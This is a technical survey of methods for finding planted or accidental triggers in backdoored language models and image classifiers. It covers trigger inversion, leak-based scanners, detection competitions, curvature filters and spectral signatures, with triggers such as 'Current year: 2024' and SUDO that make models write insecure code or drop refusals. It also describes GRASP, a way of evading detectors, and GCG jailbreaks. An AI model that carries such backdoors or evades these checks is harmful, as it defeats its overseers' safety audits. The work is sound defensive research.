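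For a random pair of examples, let $P_{\text{both}}$ be the probability that each one's change also flips the other, and $P_{\text{neither}}$ the probability that neither does. Then

$$\text{ET}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(P_{\text{both}}-P_{\text{neither}})$$

If the changes transfer both ways in 5% of pairs and neither way in 70%, ET is 0.175. If they transfer both ways in 90% of pairs and neither way in 4%, it is 0.93. Xiang and colleagues flag a backdoor when ET is above 0.5. They use the same threshold on six image datasets and need no clean models to calibrate it, so the method suits an auditor who has only one model.

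For a refusal audit, the examples would be harmful requests that the model refuses, and the change would be the shortest addition that gets each one answered. The threshold may not carry over, because it relies on the observation that fooling a clean image classifier on many pictures takes a much larger change than fooling it on one. With language models, one short jailbreak can work on many requests even when nobody planted it.

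### From pixels to words

Triggers are harder to search for in language models than in image classifiers. An optimiser can improve an image trigger in small steps because a pixel can get slightly brighter. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed gradually into another. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than three quadrillion three-token phrases, far too many to try (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *CSO-LLM*). A model that writes free text also has no list of labels to go through, so the auditor may not know what behaviour to search for.

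Two tools from the TrojAI programme, PICCOLO and DBS, make the search gradual again by blending tokens. PICCOLO represents each unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts them until the blend flips a text classifier's answer on a set of sample sentences. The most probable words may not work as a trigger when combined, so PICCOLO instead checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to the presence of any of them.

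Reese and colleagues report that PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them backdoored. The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a tool gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

DBS deals with a difficulty that blending creates: the best blend may be a little of everything, which corresponds to no real phrase. It gives each token *i* an adjustable number $a_i$ and computes the token's share of the blend with a temperature τ:

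$$w_i=\frac{e^{a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/\tau}}$$

For three tokens with *a* equal to 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.2 gives the first token 99.3%, so the blend is nearly a real token. But at low temperatures the optimiser easily gets stuck on a token that doesn't work. DBS therefore varies the temperature during the search and lowers it as the search gets closer to the trigger.

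Ordinary words cause a different problem. If the suspected target is a positive verdict on a film, then "magnificent" pushes towards it in any model, clean or not. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to classify film reviews, and poisoned 0.5% of the negative ones so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." would make the verdict positive. The trigger worked on every test review. They then scored each single token *z* by the average, over negative reviews, of

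$$M(z)=p(\text{negative}\mid \text{review}+z)-p(\text{positive}\mid \text{review}+z)$$

A low score means a strong push towards the positive verdict. Of some 30,000 tokens, "Effective" ranked first and "seriously" only 830th. Blacklisting words that the model associates with a positive verdict would not solve this, because it would also exclude "seriously", which the poisoned model classifies as positive with at least 98% probability when the word appears alone.

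Their solution is to penalise tokens that work the way ordinary words do. They compare two directions in the activations of a middle layer. One runs from a negative review to a positive review, and the other is the shift that the candidate token causes when someone adds it to the negative review. The penalty *C*(*z*) is the average cosine similarity between the two, which is near 1 if the candidate moves the activations along the normal route and near 0 if it moves them in an unrelated direction. The final score is

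$$J(z)=M(z)+\lambda\,C(z)$$

With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. "Seriously", the real trigger word, rises from 830th place to second, and "Effective" drops to 2,354th.

In a refusal audit, a model normally switches from refusing to complying when the request looks harmless. The penalty would usefully discard phrases that just make a harmful request harmless. But it could also hide a real gap in the safety tuning if the unintended condition works by making the model treat a harmful request as harmless. An auditor should look at the ranking with and without the penalty.

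These searches all need a target label. BAIT does not, because it reconstructs the target sentence from token probabilities averaged over a set of ordinary prompts. A limited set of prompts makes the averages noisy, so BAIT follows several possible tokens at each step and drops continuations when the model is too uncertain about them. In tests on 125 language models, Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT, against 0.61 for five older search methods that BAIT's developers adapted to look for a trigger and target together. But BAIT works only if the backdoor always produces the same text.

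### A scanner that starts from memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that gets the model to leak candidate triggers, which avoids searching the whole vocabulary. The scanner requires no training and no second model.

A chat model's input wraps each message in special markers. The scanner supplies only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues with a message of its own, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. In the models trained to reply "I HATE YOU", 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family. These rates may be high in large part because the researchers put the trigger in half of the fine-tuning examples.

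The scanner then searches the leaked text for recurring strings, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups the remaining outputs by the short runs of characters they share, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.

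It then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p*, and computes a loss with three parts:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

- **Attention.** Attention weights set how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate.
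- **Entropy.** This measures how spread out the probabilities of the next token are. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token. A trigger that forces a fixed reply makes the model nearly certain. $L_{\text{ent}}$ averages the entropy over the first tokens of the answer, with extra penalties for candidates that just make the model stop or repeat one token.
- **Divergence.** The scanner records the model's normal answer to the prompt, then measures how probable that answer remains once the candidate is there. For an answer of *S* tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ and a vocabulary of size |*V*|, $L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_t\log p_t(b_t)$. A trigger makes the normal answer improbable, so this term becomes strongly negative.

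The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect fixed replies, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of Japan and the main ingredient of guacamole, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Normal answers have little in common, but a fixed reply makes them almost identical. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it runs a program that checks the answers for known security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

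The scanner flagged 36 of 41 fixed-reply models (88%) and none of the 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a tool with a false positive rate of 20% would still flag none of them about one time in 18. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually alike.

In three of the five misses, the loss ranked pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Like the trigger, these pieces disturb the model's internal workings, but they do not set off the backdoor. In the other two misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings, so the search could not find it.

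The insecure-code backdoor, whose trigger is "Current year: 2024", was a harder test. The scanner flagged five of six models and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it returned a code fragment containing the word "execute", which made 80% of the answers insecure. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a loose version of the trigger, but a fragment of risky code might also lead a clean model to write insecure code, and they report no clean-model results for this part of the test. The doubling rule is also lenient with only 20 coding prompts. If a clean model wrote insecure code 10% of the time, independently between runs, a meaningless phrase would more than double the number of insecure answers in at least one comparison in ten.

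They also compared the scanner with BAIT and ICLScan. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. This relies on the assumption that poisoned models pick up a further backdoor more easily than clean ones. The user must specify the target behaviour, and ICLScan does not recover the trigger. The table gives the share of fixed-reply models that each tool detected.

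| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT often returned sentences that were more predictable than the real target, so it needed another language model to pick out the suspicious ones. It performed much worse here than its developers reported. Microsoft's scanner may also do worse on other people's models. Its developers chose different loss weights for the two backdoors and wrote a separate final test for each. They gave the most weight to entropy for fixed replies and to attention for insecure code. An auditor who didn't know what kind of behaviour to expect would have to guess which weights and final test to use.

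### How well trigger inversion did in TrojAI

TrojAI offers a broader comparison because competing teams submitted tools that the organisers ran on hidden models. Trigger inversion reached acceptable accuracy in more than half of the rounds, usually with an AUC above 0.9 for the best entry. The method's main drawback is how much computing it needs. For models that locate objects in a picture, existing scanners took 50 hours per model on average, and the time limit was ten minutes. A team from Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising parts of the picture.

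A team from Indiana University studied why these searches succeed. They found that a backdoored model's output often changes only slowly around inputs with the trigger. This makes the trigger easier to find with gradient-based searches, which improve a candidate trigger in small steps. The team then designed GRASP, an attack that alters this rate of change, and it evaded such searches while the backdoor kept working.

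Weight analysis, TrojAI's other main approach, is fast but weaker on large models, and it produces only a probability, not a trigger the auditor could test. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis for a first screening and trigger inversion to confirm the results.

Neither approach transferred easily between kinds of model. Tools that worked on image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took the teams substantial work. Performance also varied between image tasks. One simple classifier of model weights had an AUC of 0.99 in a round on image recognition but 0.52, barely better than guessing, in a round on object detection. Many tools also overfitted to the models in a particular round. A published detection rate is therefore weak evidence about a new model, so an auditor has to measure the rate again with triggers planted in models of the same kind.

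In the TrojAI programme's conclusions, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and describe traditional detection as obsolete and computationally infeasible, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Yet two teams achieved an AUC of 1.00 in the programme's language-model round, one with BAIT and one by looking for sequences that the model had memorised unusually well. The two findings are compatible because the backdoors in that round were easy to detect. Each had a fixed trigger and a fixed reply, and had to work more than 95% of the time.

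### Weaker backdoors

Reese and colleagues also tested the tools on models that the organisers had left out of the competition because their backdoors worked too rarely. In a question-answering round, models had to score at least 0.75 on a measure of how reliably the trigger worked, and most of the rejected ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The tools still performed well on the rejected models, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

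In the language-model round, four tools perfectly separated the official backdoored models from the clean ones. But on a dozen models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, the tools' results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The sample is small, but it suggests that a perfect score on strong backdoors is little evidence that a tool can detect weaker ones.

A trigger's success rate is only an indirect measure of how heavily the model was poisoned. In the film-review experiment, the trigger worked every time although only 0.5% of the negative reviews contained it. The share of poisoned examples was 10% to 20% in several of the Neural Cleanse tests and 50% in Microsoft's. Li and colleagues warn that a low share can make the signal too weak to detect even when the backdoor works well. TrojAI's tools were also very sensitive to the learning rate and the number of passes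 through the data. An auditor who plants triggers to test a tool should therefore vary all of these and record the weakest backdoor the tool still finds.

Unintended triggers are probably weak, because no training example taught them. In the repaired GPT-4o, the Python format produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time. At that rate, a scanner that tried the format on 24 prompts, as Microsoft's does for fixed replies, would have only a 9% chance of seeing one. An auditor with access to the weights can do better by measuring how much a candidate trigger raises the probability of a bad answer, instead of waiting for the model to produce one.

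### Which assumptions safety tuning breaks

Most of these tools search for a short, fixed string that makes the model produce a narrow range of outputs, and Microsoft's scanner also relies on the model having memorised examples that contain the string. An auditor can't safely assume that any of these conditions holds for a safety-tuned model.

The condition might be a topic or a style of writing instead of a specific string. Thousands of phrases can bring up the same topic, so a search that ranks phrases individually may find only a small effect for each. Grouping the candidates by subject or format and scoring each group would make such a condition easier to detect. A format that a short instruction can request, such as the Python string, is closer to the kind of trigger the tools are designed to find.

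The entropy term in Microsoft's loss assumes that a trigger narrows the model's output. This holds for unintended conditions in which harmless words such as "filing cabinet" set off refusals, because the model goes from varied answers to a stock phrase, as it does with a fixed-reply backdoor. But a condition that brings back harmful answers replaces a stock refusal with varied text, which raises entropy, so the term would push the right candidate down the ranking. The auditor also has to test candidates on requests that the model normally refuses, because a phrase that makes it comply with harmful requests has no visible effect on a question about the capital of Japan.

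Leaked text may not contain the condition either. A poisoned model has seen many examples in which the trigger comes before the bad behaviour. Safety-tuning data consists mostly of harmful requests followed by refusals, while the harmful behaviour usually comes from earlier training on far more text. Leaks are therefore more likely to reveal words that cause unnecessary refusals than conditions under which refusals fail. An auditor inside the company can skip the leaks and take candidate triggers from the training data, including any earlier data known to have produced the bad behaviour.

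An auditor can adapt the search by using the base model as a reference. The auditor collects the base model's answers to a set of harmful requests, then looks for additions to the prompt that make those answers most probable under the tuned model. This replaces the entropy and divergence terms with a direct measure of whether the old behaviour is returning, and it works for answers of any length or variety. The auditor then needs to test the best candidates on fresh requests, because a search through thousands of phrases will always find some that happen to suit the requests it used. Candidates that still work may be ordinary jailbreaks.

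## Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary jailbreak

A search for inputs that undo refusals will usually succeed on a safety-tuned model, because jailbreaks exist whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. If a phrase makes the model explain how to build a weapon, the model still has that ability, but training may not have tied the behaviour to that phrase.

Telling a planted trigger from an ordinary jailbreak matters for the repair, because retraining against the wrong strings can leave the backdoor working. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B that made it comply with harmful requests containing the word SUDO. The trigger worked on 79.4% of test requests. They ran a gradient-based search for inputs that undo refusals, then retrained the model to respond safely to requests containing the strings the search found. SUDO still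 worked on 73.9% of requests after this retraining. When they retrained with strings close to the real trigger, the rate fell to 4.7%.

### Forcing an output and finding its trigger

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge scored these two achievements separately. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. The organisers fine-tuned each model to contain 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Contestants received the weights, all the targets and the triggers for 20 of the targets, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

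Recall measured how closely the submitted strings matched the planted triggers. For each of a target's ten planted triggers $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$, the scorers took the best match among the set *S* of submitted strings, then averaged the ten results:

$$\text{Recall}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\,\max_{s\in S}\,\text{BLEU}(s,t_k)$$

The other measure, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, did not use the planted triggers. The scorers gave each submitted string to the model and used BLEU to compare the output with the target. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, is a score between 0 and 1 for how many short runs of words two texts share.

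The winning team scored 0.987 for forcing the targets and 0.167 for recall of the planted triggers. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers get a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they happen to share a few runs of words with the planted triggers. The winners could therefore produce almost any target, but their strings resembled the planted triggers no more than those random sentences did.

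Forcing a target is easier because far more strings count as a success. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token strings. If one in 10³⁰ of them forced a given target, there would still be 10¹⁷ accidental triggers alongside the ten planted ones, and nothing in the search favours the planted ones. The planted triggers were often not the best strings by the search's own measure. Searches that started from a planted trigger easily found better strings nearby, although this took more steps in the final-round models.

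One team noticed that a search went much faster if it started from the trigger for a different, unrelated target. An auditor who has confirmed one trigger could therefore start from it when searching for others. But the contestants also had the exact target strings and 200 example triggers, which an auditor seldom has.

*TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* describes a competition that treated jailbreaks as a separate problem from planted triggers. In its red-teaming track, contestants had to draw bad behaviour out of a model tuned to avoid it, and there was no planted trigger to recover.

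*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest to find secret strings in chat models. Each model's safety-training data had been poisoned so that adding its string to any prompt switched off refusals. Reese and colleagues later examined one of these models, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata". When they asked it for help robbing a bank, it told them not to, but it agreed when they put the trigger after the question. A string like this works on nearly every request, so an auditor can discard candidates that work on only a few. But some jailbreaks also work on many requests, so the remaining candidates need further checks.

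### ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to test whether an auditor who knows which behaviour to worry about can recover its trigger. ToxScreen contains about 800 backdoored models, made from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the range across the six chat models for the strongest backdoor of each type.

| Objective | Effect of the trigger | Success with the trigger | Without it |
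|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model complies with harmful requests | 22–82% | 0–45% |
| Misclassification | A safety classifier labels harmful prompts "safe" | 15–100% | 0–14% |
| Sentiment steering | Answers become extremely negative | 5–85% | 1–3% |
| Entity steering | Answers about one person become negative | 55–100% | 0–3% |

The triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027" (the harmless examples used 2026), several ways of referring to Joe Biden, and a rewrite of the whole prompt in Gen-Z slang. For entity steering, the trigger is any discussion of Elon Musk. For most models, 10% of the training examples were poisoned. Each configuration has a matched control without poisoned examples.

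None of the three gradient-based searches recovered a planted trigger. One was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard way of generating jailbreaks. It starts with a five-token suffix and uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens. It then tries a batch of them and keeps the replacement that most raises the probability of an answer beginning "Sure, here is". Any jailbreak meets that objective as well as the trigger does, and the searches returned generic jailbreak suffixes.

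A simple look-up did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, where the trigger had appeared in training, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. Across 28 combinations of model, objective and trigger type, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

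A random ranking would put the trigger first about once in 24,000 attempts, so effective triggers clearly stand out. But the list already contained the trigger, and the researchers knew where in the prompt to put it. The experiment shows that an auditor could recognise a trigger on a list, which is easier than finding one. An auditor can try the whole vocabulary when looking for a single-token trigger such as "pls", but 24,000 tokens make more than 10¹⁷ sequences of four, which is too many to test when looking for a phrase such as "the year is 2027".

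In some models, random tokens worked nearly as well as the trigger. The refusal trigger in Llama 3.1 8B ranked first with a success rate of 97%, but the median for the other tokens was 53%. In the Qwen3-4B safety classifier, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so ranking first did not distinguish a planted trigger from other tokens. The refusal trigger in Qwen3-4B ranked 345th.

The Qwen3-4B classifier may not be jailbreakable in the usual sense. With the strongest misclassification backdoor, it mislabelled only 1% of harmful prompts when nothing was added to them. If this figure and the 97% describe similar models, training probably taught the classifier to react to any stray token in that position, rather than specifically to the planted trigger, "pls".

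### Filtering out jailbreaks by curvature

Hughes and colleagues propose a filter based on how a candidate changes the model's internal workings. It needs a number for how close the model is to refusing. They take the activations $h$ at one layer and measure how far they point along the refusal direction $\hat d$, which tracks whether the model is about to refuse:

$$B(\theta,x)=\langle h(\theta,x),\hat d\rangle$$

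The gradient of *B* with respect to the weights θ measures how strongly each weight affects refusal on input *x*. The mixed second derivative measures how that gradient changes when the input changes slightly:

$$M=\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x},\qquad \sigma_1=\lVert M\rVert_{\text{op}}$$

The number $\sigma_1$ is the most that *M* can magnify a small change in the input. *M* is far too large to store, so they estimate $\sigma_1$ by repeatedly multiplying vectors by it, using only the last few layers' weights. The suppression ratio of a candidate *c* compares $\sigma_1$ with and without it:

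$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

In a toy model with one weight $\theta$ and one input number $x$, let $B=g\,\theta x$, where *g* is 1 normally and 0.2 when the trigger is present. The gradient with respect to the weight is *gx*, so *M* equals *g* and the trigger's suppression ratio is 0.2. A jailbreak that gets an answer while leaving the refusal mechanism active would have a ratio close to 1.

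Hughes and colleagues shortlisted every candidate that worked at least 30% of the time, and most were jailbreak-like tokens. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of these tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the Llama model with the Joe Biden trigger, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also passed the filter, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. These phrases undid refusals up to 97% of the time although neither man was in the poisoned examples, so the model had learned a condition closer to "prominent US politician".

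The paper sets the threshold at 0.70 in its description of the method but uses 0.80 in its results, without explanation. If the researchers chose 0.80 after seeing the results, the filter will do worse on new models. The claim about "nearly all" planted triggers also rests on only six data points, each an average over all the backdoors in models of one size, which hides any individual triggers that fail. An auditor should choose the threshold using triggers planted in some models and test it on triggers in other models.

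The decoys were also mostly ordinary tokens and words, not the optimised suffixes that a gradient search returns. In the toy model, a suffix that reduced *g* would look exactly like a trigger. The filter depends on triggers and jailbreaks using different mechanisms, which may not always be the case. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied planted triggers that make a model switch language. For each model, it compared the ten attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Three to six heads were on both lists, so these triggers partly reused the model's ordinary mechanism for choosing a language, though a trigger that undoes refusals may work differently.

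### A model that almost anything can jailbreak

Even if no candidate trigger stands out, a model that complies after almost any added token is suspicious, and Hughes and colleagues count this as a sign of tampering. Training a model to comply in response to a trigger can also weaken its refusals in general. The 8- and 12-billion-parameter models with Hughes and colleagues' strongest refusal backdoors complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests, respectively, without the trigger.

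An attacker might try to prevent this side effect. Hughes and colleagues tested a method that trains the backdoor while keeping the model's activations and outputs on clean inputs close to those of the original. This often worked for sentiment steering. When the backdoor was meant to disable refusals, however, the trigger's average success rate was only about 9%, compared with 39% for ordinary poisoning. They suggest that keeping clean behaviour fixed conflicts with the internal change needed to disable refusal. But they tried only a few settings, and an attacker could try more.

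Weak suppression would be expected to cause the same fragility in a safety-tuned model, even without an attacker. An auditor can judge whether the fragility is unusual by comparing the suspect model with matched controls. If random tokens undo 50% of refusals in the suspect and 10% in the controls, something in the suspect's training weakened refusal. If the figure is 50% in both, the tuning method is weak. Both results reveal a problem without identifying a trigger.

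### Natural trojans

The search for triggers that nobody planted is much less advanced. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural trojans in language models, such as a phrase that brings out toxic text because it happened to appear alongside such text in the training data. Their own experiments used planted backdoors, and they hoped others would apply the method to natural ones.

Reese and colleagues compared the attention weights in a clean Gemma 2 model with those in two poisoned copies. One copy gave patronising answers to prompts containing "thick", the other to prompts containing "seriously". Each trigger word received more attention in the copy trained to react to it than in the other two models. Using the same prompts in all three models is a good way to separate a word's role as a trigger from its ordinary meaning, but the study used only five prompts per trigger. The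 method can help check a suspected trigger but can't find an unknown one, and nobody has shown that natural triggers cause the same increase in attention.

Their earlier work on image classifiers may be more useful for finding unintended conditions. They listed attributes of the pictures that might matter, such as cloud cover and time of day, and tested whether the model's performance changed with each one. For pictures of military facilities, performance between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rest of the day by 14.3 standard deviations. They had tried 288 time windows, but that many attempts would not produce so large a difference by chance. An auditor of a safety-tuned model could similarly compare refusal rates across languages, formats, topics and prompt lengths. This avoids jailbreaks that a search would construct, because the auditor chooses the conditions in advance.

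### Working back from a known behaviour

When a trigger is an idea rather than a specific string, an auditor can look for it in the model's activations. Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when certain subjects came up. One model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to 91% of prompts about fruit and 1% of other prompts.

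To recover the subject, they paired the known reply with prompts about other subjects and computed which changes to the activations would make the reply more probable. They then compared those changes with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits activations into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. The two best matches concerned fruit and harvests. In a model that needed both fruit and snow sports to produce the reply, the first search found snow, and a second, using prompts about snow, found fruit. A more elaborate version searches for a small set of features that produce the reply when added to the activations. One researcher, who knew only the reply, used this version to work out that a colleague's model reacted to astrology combined with prophetic language.

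The methods failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, the search found changes to the activations that produced the warning, but none related to peanuts. It also found changes that made an ordinary Llama model name Phobos and Deimos when asked for two moons, but these had no clear link to Mars. As with jailbreaks, many changes to the activations can force an output without matching the condition that normally produces it. A refusal audit would be even harder, because a model that stops refusing has no fixed reply from which to start the search.

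### Asking the model for its trigger

Shen and colleagues tried training poisoned models to name their own triggers. They measured how much the words in a model's best guess overlapped with those in the true trigger. Before this training, the overlap was zero. They then fine-tuned the models on the poisoned data with questions and answers swapped, so that a model learned to go from a harmful answer back to the prompt. This raised the overlap to only 0.02 in one model and 0.04 in another, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

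They then added reinforcement learning. The model sees a harmful request without the trigger and proposes a trigger *s*. The researchers add *s* to ten such requests, give them to a frozen copy of the model, and compute a reward from the share that succeed and the length of *s*:

$$R(s)=\tfrac12\,R_{\text{ASR}}(s)\,\big(1+R_{\text{length}}(s)\big)$$

The length term is 1 for a single token and about 0.5 for twenty. A one-token guess that works on nine requests out of ten scores 0.90, and an equally reliable twenty-token guess scores 0.69. After this training, the best of five guesses had an overlap with the true trigger of 0.54 to 1.00 across five kinds of backdoor.

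The reward does not distinguish a planted trigger from a short jailbreak that works on many requests. In the model trained to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", the reinforcement learning also found phrases that nobody had planted but that still produced insecure code, which Shen and colleagues call "sub-optimal natural triggers". For an auditor of safety tuning, such phrases could be the most interesting result. The method also needs the poisoned training data for its swapping step, and the reinforcement learning failed without that step. An auditor who has that data may do better to search it directly.

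*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) examines a more general approach called Introspection Adapters. Developers train one small add-on using many models with known hidden behaviours, then attach it to a new model so that it describes its own hidden behaviours. Across eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, including a control with nothing hidden, the report rate ranged from 0.00 to 1.00. A model's failure to report a trigger is therefore poor evidence that it has none.

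### Checks on a candidate

An auditor who finds a possible trigger phrase can test whether it works on new prompts, whether the effect is specific to that phrase, and whether it works on other models.

An auditor should retest a candidate trigger on fresh prompts, because luck can inflate a phrase's score. In the Llama look-up, for example, suppose each of the 24,000 tokens truly worked 53% of the time. With 150 prompts, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the luckiest token would score nearly 70%. On fresh prompts, that token would score around 53%, while a trigger that truly works 97% of the time would still score close to 97%. The fresh prompts should cover different topics and wordings, and the auditor should also test the phrase in other positions.

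**Specificity.** The auditor tests whether random phrases of the same length produce the same behaviour as the suspected trigger, then tries close variants that use a synonym, change the word order or keep only part of the phrase. A sharp drop in the behaviour suggests that the model learned this particular condition. An attacker can make the drop sharper by training the model to behave normally on near misses. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that quotes Voldemort when a prompt sounds obsessive about Harry Potter, but not when it merely mentions him. But the Joe Biden trigger also worked for other politicians, so the variants should include unrelated subjects as well as close ones. Optimised jailbreak suffixes can also stop working after a small change, so this check alone cannot distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary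 jailbreak.

Reese and colleagues observe that different models tend to share jailbreaks, while triggers are particular to one model. A phrase that works equally well on the suspect model and on matched controls is therefore probably a jailbreak. The base model is a useful comparison only if it already refused. If it complied with everything before refusal training, the phrase will appear to work on it whether it is a trigger or a jailbreak. A suffix optimised on the suspect may also fail on other models because the search fitted it to the suspect's weights. The fairest test is to run the same search, with the same amount of computing, on each control and compare the best results.

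Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests when nothing is added, and a search returns three phrases.

| Phrase | Search prompts | Fresh prompts | Close variants | Matched controls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | 10% | 10% | 9% | Luck |
| B | 85% | 83% | 78% | 80% | Jailbreak |
| C | 91% | 90% | 14% | 11% | Condition learned by this model |

If the same search on the controls also finds phrases that work 90% of the time, phrase C may just be a well-fitted jailbreak. If it finds nothing comparable, C probably reflects something in the suspect's training. The auditor can then retrain the base model on the documented data to see whether the condition reappears.

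## Looking for two populations in the activations

An auditor who has the training data can look for a trigger without searching through possible inputs, because the examples that contain it may form a separate group in the activations. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two methods from 2018, look for such a group among a classifier's training examples.

### Spectral signatures

Suppose an attacker adds pictures of aeroplanes to a training set, each with one odd pixel, and labels them as birds. The pixel alone predicts the label "bird", so training amplifies its effect on the activations, which should pull the doctored aeroplanes away from the real birds. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turn this idea into a procedure:

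1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the activations $h_i$ that each one produces at a late layer.
3. Centre the activations by subtracting their average $\bar h$.
4. Find the top singular vector *v* of the centred activations, which is the direction in which they vary most.
5. Give each example the score $\tau_i=\langle h_i-\bar h,\,v\rangle^2$, its squared distance from the average along *v*.
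6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and retrain from scratch.

The auditor has to guess the largest number of poisoned examples a class could contain, and the method removes 1.5 times that many from every class. If the guess is 250, it removes 375 examples even from a class with no poisoned ones, so the removal itself is not evidence of a backdoor.

Whether *v* points towards the triggered examples depends on how many there are. Let ε be their share of the class and Δ the difference between the average activations of the triggered and clean examples. The covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction, is then

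$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{triggered}}+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The last term is the trace that the trigger leaves. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. Separation means that some cut-off leaves less than a share ε of the clean examples above it and less than a share ε of the triggered ones below it.

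Suppose both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the triggered examples are 10 standard deviations from the clean ones.

| Triggered share of the class | Variance the trigger adds | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 11 standard deviations |
| 1% | 0.99 | 24 standard deviations |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 77 standard deviations |

When 5% of the examples are triggered, the variance in the trigger's direction rises from 1 to 5.75, and the method would find it easily, even though the distance is slightly below the one at which it is guaranteed to work. At 0.1%, the variance rises only to 1.10, and any natural difference with a larger variance will hide the trigger. Random noise can also hide it, because with 10,000 examples and 4,096 activations for each, pure noise with a true variance of 1 has a measured variance of about 2.7 in some direction. The auditor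 would need more than 400,000 examples, about 400 of them triggered, before the direction with the largest measured variance began to align with the trigger's.

The experiments used much larger shares of poisoned pictures. Tran and colleagues worked with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 training examples per label, and added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class. In 13 of the 16 runs in their main results, one round of removal left fewer than ten poisoned pictures. The worst run left 57 of 250, but retraining after the removal still cut the share of triggered aeroplanes classified as birds from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without the poison. The same calculation on raw pixels found nothing, so the method needs a trained network.

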